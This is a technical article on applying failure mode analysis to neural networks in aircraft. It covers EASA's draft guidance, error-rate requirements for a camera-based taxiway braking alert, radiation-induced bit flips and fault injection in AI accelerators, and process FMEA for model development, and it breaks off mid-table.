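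The proposed risk assessment appears to include failure modes. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that CAE, a maker of flight simulators, expects it to cover them along with hazards specific to AI. That is one company's interpretation of a draft, and an applicant could identify failure modes without completing an FMEA worksheet. Halldale also reports that EASA intends to limit the criticality of AI applications at first, as its concept paper does.

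In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent.

The new draft may loosen the limits on assurance levels. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could develop it one level lower than its failures would otherwise require. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If the final text keeps this reduction, an FMEA would no longer be enough to explain a component's assurance level, because the worksheet has no column for accidents the component prevents.

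### The industry standard and the FAA

Applicants will also need an industry standard that sets out the development work in detail. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That month, EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE also plans a document of supporting information for mid-2027, according to its work programme.

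EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the call for comments on the draft, describes a process standard for development and certification approval and does not mention failure mode analysis. A team following ED-324 would presumably still use ARP4761A for its FMEA and would have to adapt the method to neural networks itself.

The FAA has published less than EASA that bears directly on the question. Its report with Daedalean is expressly not policy. Its 2024 circular on system safety accepts FMEA for aircraft equipment in general, so an applicant with a neural network can use the method, but the circular does not explain how to fill in the difficult columns. The two agencies' approaches may converge. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight deck automation.

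### Whether anything has been certified

The 2026 announcements and press reports on this work name no system with a neural network that EASA or the FAA has certified on this basis. The AI systems that EASA presented in Cologne that September were entries in a competition. Ryan describes one of the ten finalists, a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options. Its developer stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

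A neural network may already have been approved, or be close to approval, without an announcement. Certification review items are usually confidential, and EASA can use them before its general rules take effect. The first approval could therefore come from a single project, with an FMEA that nobody outside the project can read.

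## Aircraft emergency braking: from a safety objective to an error rate

EASA asks applicants to turn a network's error metrics into a probability for each failure mode. The calculation can also be reversed, to derive the network's maximum error rate from the probability that the safety assessment permits. Two conference papers do this for an emergency braking system that warns pilots who are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) presented the first assessment, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference. Pai revised it for the same conference a year later, correcting an error and setting out the mathematics.

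### How the system warns the crew

A forward-facing camera films the taxiway. For each image, a neural network determines whether there is a No Entry sign and where. Conventional software counts the detections in twelve successive images and confirms the sign if there are enough detections, even if they aren't consecutive. A controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

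Both assessments assume a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot who takes three seconds to react, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and detection from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft rolls 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, so the alert has to come at least 66 metres before the sign. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection from the twelve images.

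The pilots remain responsible for spotting signs, and the system helps if they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore rated both a loss and a malfunction of the alert as Minor, which allows each a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. That rating would not hold without a pilot. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which covers an earlier system by some of the same engineers, describes a version for autonomous taxiing that could need development assurance level A or B.

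They assumed an average flight of four hours, over which 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³. According to Pai, they allotted a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs the network misses in their fault tree. They then halved the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an average flight passes two No Entry signs. Pai calls this a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but after the halving it is the permitted probability of missing one sign. If a taxi route passed ten such signs, a system that only just met the limit would exceed the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allotted per flight by a factor of five.

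### A failure probability for a model

To compare a network with this limit, an analyst needs to define its probability of failure. Pai uses

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is how often x occurs in service, and 1(x) is one if the network gets x wrong and zero if it gets x right. Suppose 4% of sign images have the sun behind the sign, and the network misses the sign in half of those and in no others. Its failure probability is then 2%.

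Pai proves that for a network with a yes-or-no output, this sum equals the generalisation error if every wrong answer counts as one and every right answer as zero. The share of test images the network gets wrong therefore estimates the quantity the safety assessment needs, as long as the test images occur in the same proportions as in service.

Pai then enters the network's malfunction as an event at the bottom of the fault tree. This departs from the practice recommended in ARP4761A, where such events are hardware failures with known rates. He follows that practice for the rest of the system and leaves out logic errors in the braking controller and the flight warning system. He argues that a fault tree can use any probability, whether or not it comes from a failure rate, and that the sum above gives one.

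That argument also applies to conventional software. An analyst could write the same sum for a program with a bug, using the frequency of the inputs that trigger it. In practice, though, programmers fix the bugs they find, so the sum for a finished program covers only unknown errors, which are usually too rare to measure. If a network misses one sign image in ten, its developers can measure that error rate with a few thousand images, and they may decide to fly the network anyway.

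### Twelve images, six hits

Pai calls an image a hit if the network detects the sign with the correct position and label, and a miss otherwise. He requires six hits out of twelve for confirmation, so the system fails to confirm a sign when there are seven or more misses. If each image is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

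C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. So a network that misses a tenth of all sign images would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

The number of hits required also affects false alerts. The next table applies the same formula to three thresholds. Its last column is based on the illustrative assumption that the network reports a sign in 10% of images without one.

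| Hits required | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert per twelve images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Requiring one fewer hit lets the developers use a weaker network but produces about eight times as many false alerts. Pai leaves false alerts to future work and acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

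Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a formula for counting rare events, to choose five hits and a miss rate of up to 0.19. Pai considers their justification weak, and they acknowledged that the binomial formula is more precise. With their values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of twelve images by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. This requirement is hard to use as written. It permits only two misses in a set, although the system can tolerate six, and a network that met the 0.1 requirement exactly would still exceed this ratio in about 11% of sets.

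### How many test images

The developers can only estimate the miss rate from a sample. Pai therefore uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. The measured rate may be at most 0.1 and the true rate at most 0.124, so the gap must stay below 0.024. Pai halves this to 0.012 as a safety margin. With δ = 0.001, the network must be tested on at least 26,393 independent images. If it misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At 0.112, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per sign, half the limit.

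Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more images than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative that needs fewer. With the same ε and δ, it would need about 6,800 images. Both figures are valid only if the images are independent, so the developers might have to film thousands of separate encounters with signs.

### When the images fail together

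The same assumption is much more dangerous when it is used to calculate the miss rate. In Daedalean's landing system, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, more than twice the time the braking system has for all twelve images.

In the extreme case, all twelve images of a sign are hits or all twelve are misses. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. In a milder case, the network might miss every image of one sign in a hundred, perhaps because snow partly covers it, and 9% of the images of all other signs. Its average miss rate would still be about 10%, but the system would miss slightly more than 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit.

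The limit allows only one completely missed sign in 5,000, so whether the system meets it depends mostly on how often it misses a sign completely. The average over images gives little information about that.

The binomial formula becomes even more misleading when the consequences are severe. If the same system had to meet a limit a million times stricter, the step from Minor to Catastrophic on the FAA's scale, the formula would lower the permitted miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.016. The correct limit would be one missed sign in five billion, and a single kind of sign that the network never recognises would exceed that limit. A team relying on the formula could reach 0.016 with a moderately better network and wrongly conclude that it was safe enough to steer an aircraft without a pilot.

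Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but says he uses the binomial formula only to set requirements. The developers must verify the component with real, correlated sequences of images, and he rules out the binomial model for that step. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong, and concludes that his requirements are the "tolerable worst-case".

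The defence holds for the requirement that the component as a whole miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. If developers verify that figure on realistic sequences, they have allowed for correlation, however they derived the figure. But the defence doesn't hold for the required miss rate of 0.1 per image, because a network can meet it while the component still misses far too many signs. If random errors lie in the middle of the range, a real network can do worse than random. Meeting the per-image figure isn't necessary either, since a network that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 and would always reach six hits. The 0.1 is a reasonable target for the team that trains the network, but it should not count as evidence in the safety assessment.

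Verifying the component directly takes a lot of data. To show with 99.9% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, the developers would need about 34,500 independent encounters with no misses. That is not much more than the 26,393 independent images calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, and if each image has to come from a different encounter, using images saves much less data collection than it appears to. The direct test also measures the right quantity, which is the rate at which the system misses signs.

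Pai notes that his calculation also assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact and in order, that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and that the miss rate stays the same from image to image. He argues that the rate is constant because all the images come from the same process. This is doubtful, since a sign looks almost 30% larger at 66 metres than at 85, and the network may find it more easily. The miss rate can also drift if the airports change, so he wants developers to state, with any failure probability, how long they expect conditions to remain stable.

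### The missing alert

The error Pai found is in the list of failure conditions, and correcting the numbers would not have fixed it. Dmitriev and colleagues listed two ways for the alert to fail: loss of the alert without the crew's knowledge, and malfunction, by which they meant an alert when there was no sign. They then put missed signs under loss of the alert in their fault tree. Pai objects that an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both working.

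| What happens | Equipment | Possible cause | Dmitriev and colleagues | Pai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops without warning | Failed | Broken processor | Loss | Loss |
| No alert at a sign | Working | Seven or more misses in twelve images | Loss | Malfunction |
| Alert without a sign | Working | Network mistakes another object for a sign | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The numbers hardly changed, because both conditions are Minor and Pai kept the old probability budget for easier comparison. In an FMEA, however, the difference between them would affect most columns. For a system that has stopped, the analyst would enter hardware faults as causes and a self-test as the detection method, but a network that misses a sign still passes every self-test. If the two failures share a row, the worksheet will list a detection method that works for only one of them, and nobody will look for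 the snow or low sun that causes the other.

The reclassification also means that false alerts and missing alerts have to share one limit, because both now count as malfunctions. Pai gives the network's whole share of this limit to missing alerts, which leaves nothing for false alerts until he extends the method.

Seven people wrote the first assessment, and a NASA committee reviewed it. Their mistake is easy to make with equipment that breaks, because a relay that does not respond is usually faulty. The 1980 military checklist would have helped, since it lists failure to operate when required separately from loss of output. Analysts have to apply a checklist to the network's function as well as to the hardware that contains it.

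Pai's own list may still be incomplete, because it has no entry for a late alert. His calculation counts a sign that the software confirms too late as a missed sign, but the two are different for the crew. At 30 knots, an alert 50 metres before the sign would leave only about four metres for braking after the pilot's three-second reaction, so the aircraft would pass the sign at nearly full speed. An automatic brake, which needs about 20 metres, could still stop in time. The effect of a late alert therefore depends on whether the pilot or the automatic system brakes, which is a good reason to give it its own row.

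### Whether a network should have a failure probability at all

The alternative is to treat a network like any other software and assign it a development assurance level without a probability. The strongest evidence for this approach is that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). This record counts only failures in which software departed from its requirements, so it leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. The record also comes from programs that people wrote instruction by instruction, and the paper itself proposes a statistical method for certifying AI.

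Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, concluded that a network could meet every level D objective of the existing software standard, provided that it does not learn in flight. In their scheme, training is part of system design, and the software team receives the finished network as a detailed design and only has to turn its arithmetic into code. Nobody can trace individual weights to requirements, but the standard does not require this at level D, because its objectives for such detailed requirements begin at level C.

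In *Runway Sign Classifier*, the three engineers and their colleagues later upgraded the system to level C. Paul, Prince and colleagues take a different approach to a runway alignment system in a 2026 report for the FAA. They use the FAA's Overarching Properties, which require that the intended functions are the right ones, that the implementation performs them correctly, and that anything extra in the implementation does no harm. None of the three properties is a probability. The second is difficult for a neural network to satisfy, because some of its answers will be wrong in normal conditions.

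All this work can establish that the code on the aircraft computes what the trained network should compute, but it gives much less information about whether the network recognises signs. For example, test coverage for conventional software usually measures whether the tests have run every statement and branch of the program. A network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on a single random image can run all of its code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel acknowledge this and call for additional checks.

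Their scheme also needs an error rate, although they do not present it that way. Even at level D, the software team has to test the network against high-level requirements, including performance requirements. Nobody can require a sign detector to find every sign, so the requirement has to state how many it may miss. If that number does not come from the safety assessment, the developers have to choose it some other way. Two years later, all three were among the engineers who allocated part of the safety objective to the braking network.

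Delseny and colleagues reject the levels-only view, although they devote many pages to the problems with probabilities. They argue that software standards deal only with systematic errors, whereas machine learning also produces random ones, so a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. Pai regards a trained network as deterministic but also wants an acceptable error rate in the specification.

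Their white paper distinguishes three situations:

- If the model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, something independent of the model has to protect the system, and careful development alone will not help.
- If the two are of similar size, the developers have to control both the model's errors and ordinary development mistakes.
- If the model's error rate is far below the acceptable risk, only development mistakes matter, and the existing standards are enough.

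The levels-only view is right in the last situation, but a developer has to estimate the error rate to know whether a system is in that situation. The braking network is in the first situation, with a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image and a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The rule that counts hits is not independent protection, because its only input is the network's answers. The pilot is closer to being independent protection, at least when a sign is easy for a person to see.

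Delseny and colleagues warn that error rates measured on a dataset cannot serve as safety figures as they stand. For a large network, one classical bound on the difference between training error and error in service would need around 10¹⁵ examples to reach a margin of 10⁻⁵, because it has to hold for every network the training could have produced. Hoeffding's inequality needs far fewer images because developers apply it to one finished network, using images they kept out of training.

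The white paper also shows that the conversion to failures per hour depends heavily on the surroundings. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour in a city where someone appears every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the country where someone appears every hour. For very rare events, Delseny and colleagues would interpret a probability as a degree of belief, and they want assessors to state which interpretation they use in every assessment.

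These are good reasons to treat the number with caution, but not to leave it out. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends that hazard analyses use the upper bound on a model's error instead of the measured error, and add the probability that the computer running the model fails. The upper bound allows for the limited number of test images, but not for conditions missing from them.

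A network can also have both a level and a probability, since they cover different problems. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives a sample entry for a runway detector in which the failure mode is "Runway not detected", the class is Major, the level is C and the permitted probability is 10⁻⁴ per approach. The level addresses development mistakes, while the probability limits how often the finished network may miss a runway even if its developers made no mistakes. The permitted probability is based on the severity of the failure and set before training, so the developers cannot adjust it to suit the finished network. If they cannot show that the network meets the limit, they have to change the design or restrict where the system may operate.

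## Random hardware faults in the chips that run neural networks

Wear may permanently damage a circuit in the chip that runs a neural network, and radiation can flip bits in the memory that holds the network's weights and intermediate values. These failures are random, like a relay's, and engineers can measure their rate, so the criticality formula applies almost unchanged.

### How one flipped bit changes a number

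Neutrons are the main concern at cruising altitude. Cosmic rays produce them by hitting nitrogen and oxygen atoms in the upper atmosphere, and a neutron that hits an atom in a chip can flip a memory cell from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2023) puts the neutron flux at 40,000 feet on high-latitude routes at about 500 times that at sea level in New York. The flip does no lasting damage, and the cell works normally once the computer writes a new value to it.

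The harm depends on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 give the fraction. A weight of 0.5 would change as follows:

| Flipped bit | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

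The effect of a bit flip also depends on the stored value. If the top exponent bit flips in a weight between 1 and 2, all the exponent bits are then ones, which encodes infinity or "not a number". The same flip in a weight between 2 and 4 shrinks the value almost to zero.

Networks for small onboard computers often use 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. If these integers represent values from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/128, a single bit flip can change a weight by at most 1. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) accordingly rates floating-point numbers as the least resilient format and integers as highly resilient.

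### How a fault injection experiment works

To find out how often a flip matters, engineers cause faults on purpose:

1. They choose a fault model, such as one flipped bit in one stored weight.
2. They run the undamaged network on a set of test images and save its outputs.
3. They flip a randomly chosen bit and run the same images again.
4. They compare the outputs. The fault is masked if nothing changed, degraded if the numbers changed but the answer is still usable, and critical if the answer is wrong.
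5. They restore the bit and repeat the test with another one.

A network has far too many bits to test them all, so engineers take a sample. When the number of possible faults is large, the sample size is

n = t² · p · (1 − p) / e²

where e is the acceptable margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of harmful faults. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the cautious choice. A margin of 2.5 percentage points then needs about 1,540 flips, however large the network is.

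In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) checked such sampling against a complete test, which took 9.4 million bit flips in the intermediate values of a small image classifier. Their method groups stored values that react similarly to a flip, and it found the same weak points with 34,934 flips, mainly the top exponent bit and the first layers. Their target margin was one percentage point, which would be too coarse for an FMECA in which fewer than 1% of faults are harmful.

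The choice of fault model in step 1 also affects the result. A single flipped bit is a reasonable model of a neutron strike on memory, but a poor model of wear in the logic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor. About half of the corrupted output values became zero. Among the corrupted values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit.

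### What share of faults changes the output

In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in the registers of a simulated 8-bit accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. They ran three small image classifiers on it. The table gives the share of critical faults in the most sensitive register.

| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Critical faults, worst register |
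|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | up to 30% |

The most sensitive registers were 32 bits wide and added up partial results, so a flipped bit could cause a large error. Faults in the 8-bit registers were rarely critical. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the high figure for photographs to the network's low accuracy, since a small numerical error can more easily change an uncertain answer. An analyst who injects faults only while the network processes clear daylight images would therefore probably underestimate the harm that faults cause in fog.

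In a larger study, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) injected 155,000 single-bit flips into a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. In the floating-point version, flips of the top exponent bit caused most of the damage. The most sensitive parameters were scaling factors between 1 and 2, because flipping that bit turns them into "not a number", which spreads through the network and ruins the whole output. In the 8-bit version, bit flips in the weights had little effect outside the first layer. The constants that each layer adds to its results, which were still 32 bits long, were more sensitive.

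The team also removed 99% of the network's parameters, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each bit flip then did more harm on average, because fewer of the remaining parameters were unimportant. But the smaller network has about a hundredth as many bits for a neutron to hit. In the criticality formula, pruning lowers λ and raises β, so the analyst has to recalculate both.

Agiakatsikas and colleagues placed an AMD chip in a neutron beam while it ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 8-bit weights. Part of the chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits users configure by loading settings into memory. In three hours, the beam delivered as many neutrons as the chip would receive in about 8.5 million hours at 40,000 feet. Of 5,985 runs, 49.5% were unaffected and 48.2% gave slightly different numbers but the right class. Another 0.8% gave the wrong class, and 1.5%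 crashed.

### An illustrative criticality calculation

These measurements provide every factor in the formula. Suppose the same chip runs a vision network for two hours at 40,000 feet with no protection against bit flips. The example is illustrative, because no aircraft function depends on ResNet-50's classes.

- **λ** is the rate of bit flips. For the memories in the FPGA part of the chip, the beam data imply one flip every 1.8 months at this altitude, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.
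- **α** is the share of flips that occur in each type of memory.
- **β** is the chance that a flip leads to a wrong class. During the ResNet-50 test, these memories should have suffered about 6,500 flips, and 46 runs gave a wrong class, so β is about 0.0071. The test did not separate the errors by type of memory, so the example uses the same β for all three.

| Location of the flip | α | C for a two-hour flight |
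|---|---|---|
| Block memory, which holds weights and intermediate values | 0.72 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Configuration memory, which defines the circuits | 0.17 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shift registers | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ wrong answers per flight, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a wrong answer were a Major failure condition, this rate would be within the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, but it would be 54 times the limit for a Hazardous condition. Computer crashes would occur about twice as often as wrong answers, and they need separate rows because the aircraft can detect them more easily.

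The least certain factor is β. In the beam test, the team reset the board whenever a result was wrong or slightly altered. In flight, an unrepaired flip in a stored weight could last until landing, and a camera taking six images a second would deliver 43,200 images in two hours. A flip that only slightly alters the output for one image might change the answer for a harder one. If all the tolerable errors eventually became harmful, β would be about 0.45 and the total would be more than 60 times as high. The true value of β is probably between the value used here and 0.45, because some flips affect only intermediate values, which the next image overwrites.

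*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that persisted in this way. A classifier running on a similar chip in a proton beam labelled 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test set contained no birds. The errors stopped only because the team reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

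All nine failures in that experiment began while a wide beam also covered the external memory chip, which had no error correction. The team could not establish that this memory caused the failures, because they had also changed the order of the runs and the dose. Still, the calculation above leaves out external memory, so its λ may be too low.

A single β also leaves out the effect of timing. A wrong runway position does more harm just before touchdown than two miles out. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the bits and moments at which a flip would most endanger a car. Their search found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method. Such a search can help an analyst fill in the effects column, but it cannot supply β, because it looks for the worst cases instead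 of sampling faults in proportion to how often they occur.

### Defences

**Error-correcting memory** stores check bits with each word of data, usually enough to repair one flipped bit per word and detect two. Scrubbing reads through the memory and repairs flips before they accumulate. Agiakatsikas and colleagues turned scrubbing off because it can repair 1,700 flips a minute in the configuration memory, while the neutron beam caused only about eight. They never found two flips from one neutron in the same protected block of that memory, because the manufacturer places neighbouring cells in different blocks.

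Error correction works less well without such a layout. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated particle strikes, a third of which flipped several adjacent bits. They measured how long a network could run before its error grew by half and someone had to reload the weights. Standard error correction extended this time by only 7%. Ma and Bloom nearly doubled it by training the network so that its weights follow a regular pattern, which lets software find weights that break the pattern and rebuild them. An analyst therefore needs to know how the memory is laid out before entering error correction as a compensating provision.

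**Range checks** reject or limit impossibly large values. They work well against a flipped top exponent bit, but they miss errors that produce ordinary numbers. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, only 1% of corrupted values were infinite or "not a number". Limiting intermediate values can also harm a network that outputs quantities, such as the runway extractor in Daedalean's landing system, because its output depends on the exact size of those values. Ma and Bloom consider the technique better suited to classifiers.

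**Redundant computation** runs the same calculation on two circuits to detect a fault, or on three to outvote the faulty result. Identical copies of a network make the same errors on difficult images, but they are useful against hardware faults because a neutron will normally hit only one of them. Three copies need more than three times the chip area and power of one. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reduces this overhead by triplicating only the most critical weights.

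A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops responding, catches crashes but not wrong answers. During the run of "birds", results arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, reports that faults in an unprotected controller mostly caused incorrect results and rarely caused a hang. Memon and colleagues therefore recommend checking the results themselves. One simple check is to run a stored image with a known answer every few seconds. This does not detect the network's own errors, but it would have exposed the "bird" fault within seconds.

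### The obstacles with graphics processors

Most developers train their networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which are also fast enough to run them on an aircraft. Daedalean's products need two to five trillion operations a second for each camera. The company prefers FPGAs to GPUs for this work, for reasons it gives in Appendix B of the report by Cima and colleagues.

GPUs are hard to certify for aircraft mainly because applicants cannot get enough information about them. EASA's guidance on electronic hardware, AMC 20-152A, expects applicants to obtain a component's manuals and its list of known defects. GPU manufacturers treat much of this information as a trade secret and often fix defects in their driver software without announcing it. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements and partly reverse-engineered a driver, but still could not get the information it needed. Manufacturers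 also replace their GPU designs every few years, whereas an aircraft stays in service for decades.

GPUs also contain programs that their buyers cannot inspect. One AMD model needs about 650 kilobytes of such code, which controls its power supply and schedules its work. Manufacturers may disable faulty regions of a chip and sell the rest, so two units of the same product can differ in their timing. A late answer is a separate failure mode, and an analyst would struggle to estimate its rate from tests on one unit.

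Another EASA document, AMC 20-193, covers multicore processors and assumes that each program stays on the core assigned to it at start-up. A GPU, however, distributes its work among thousands of small cores while it runs. It can also take control of the computer's main memory and delay the central processor, so an FMEA would have to include effects on other software. Daedalean considers compliance with AMC 20-193 possible but hard.

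This is the 2021 view of one supplier, Daedalean, which had already chosen FPGAs. Tung and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, have since shown that a manufacturer can study its own processor's failure modes in detail. But they did not name the product, and they tested small arithmetic programs instead of whole networks, so an aircraft developer could not take α or β from their results. FPGAs have their own weakness, because a bit flip in the configuration memory can change the circuit itself.

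### Errors of the undamaged network

Fault-injection tests compare a network's answers with and without the fault, and the fault-free answer is the reference even when it is wrong. The LeNet that Jonckers and colleagues tested on photographs misclassifies about 29% of them on a fault-free chip. If a bit flip leaves one of those wrong answers unchanged, the fault counts as masked. Memon and colleagues used only ten images, all of which their network had classified correctly before the test.

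An analysis of hardware faults leaves out the errors a network makes on a working chip, which can be far more frequent than those caused by faults. In the illustrative calculation, hardware faults cause about five wrong answers in a million hours. A network that misreads one image in 10,000 makes a few errors an hour without any hardware fault, and error-correcting memory would not prevent them. The fault tree therefore needs a separate event for these errors, like the one in Pai's assessment of the braking system.

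## Applying FMEA to the process that produces the network

When a network gives wrong answers on a working chip, the cause is often in how the network was developed. The FMEA table for Daedalean's landing system lists causes such as too little training data on objects that resemble runways. To prevent that, someone has to find out why the data were missing. Perhaps nobody asked for pictures of rivers, or the labelling team discarded them as irrelevant. Process FMEA examines such mistakes step by step, and a team can start the analysis before training anything.

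### Rows for steps instead of parts

Car makers use process FMEA mainly for production lines. A row might cover tightening a wheel bolt and list how the step could go wrong, what that would do to the car, and which control should prevent or catch the mistake. For a neural network, the equivalent of the production line is the development process, and the product is the trained model. EASA and Daedalean drew this process as a W. This invented worksheet is for a network that locates runways.

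| Step | Failure mode | Effect on the model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | All flights take place in summer | It misreads runways under snow | Compare the images with the operational design domain and fly again in the missing conditions |
| Labelling | Labellers mark the start of the pavement instead of the painted threshold | It places the runway too close to the aircraft | Compare labels with surveyed coordinates |
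| Splitting | Images of one approach go into both the training and the test set | None, but its measured error is too low | Assign whole airports to one set |
| Training | The network memorises its training runways | It makes large errors on other runways | Check it on runways kept out of training |
| Conversion | Rounding the weights shifts the answers | It does worse on the aircraft than in the laboratory | Repeat the test on the aircraft's computer |
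| Updating | The new version is better on average but worse in haze | It fails in a condition the old version handled | Repeat all earlier tests and compare the results by condition |

The labelling row lists the most dangerous of the six failures because testing would not reveal it. On some runways, the painted threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement. Suppose the distance is 200 metres and the labellers consistently mark the start of the pavement instead of the threshold. On a normal three-degree approach, the guidance would keep the aircraft about ten metres too low. If the same people labelled the test images, a network that reproduced their mistake perfectly would have a measured error of zero.

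Labellers can also disagree about unclear images. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of a person who could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and notes that a team may need as many as six independent votes on a label. Voting helps with random slips but not when all the voters follow the same wrong instruction, so the worksheet needs separate rows for slips and for bad instructions.

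A mistake in splitting the data doesn't change the network, but it makes the test results less reliable. If a team puts a random fifth of the images from a video into the test set, 96% of the test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the network is tested on images nearly the same as those it was trained on. Daedalean's typical errors were about ten times as large on unfamiliar runways as on new images of familiar ones, which suggests how much error a careless split could hide. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists both label quality and the separation of training and test data among the safety concerns for the networks in driverless cars.

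### The Torc template

Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, has published a much longer worksheet with the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, divide development into eleven steps:

1. Request the data the problem calls for.
2. Collect the data.
3. Import them into one store.
4. Check them for gaps, corruption and sensor faults.
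5. Clean and transform them for training.
6. Choose a type of model and train it.
7. Tune its settings.
8. Analyse its errors.
9. Deploy it on the hardware it will run on.
10. Validate it on unseen data.
11. Analyse feedback from service.

For each step, Schmitt and colleagues describe what it should contribute, list how it could fail and why, and attach a practice that machine-learning engineers already use. They released the template with these columns filled in, for anyone to adapt. A team that uses it adds the effects on the larger system, the scores, the recommended actions and a person responsible for each.

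Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of failures. These three rows from step 5 all concern the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing".

| Guide word | Cause | Practice listed as a control |
|---|---|---|
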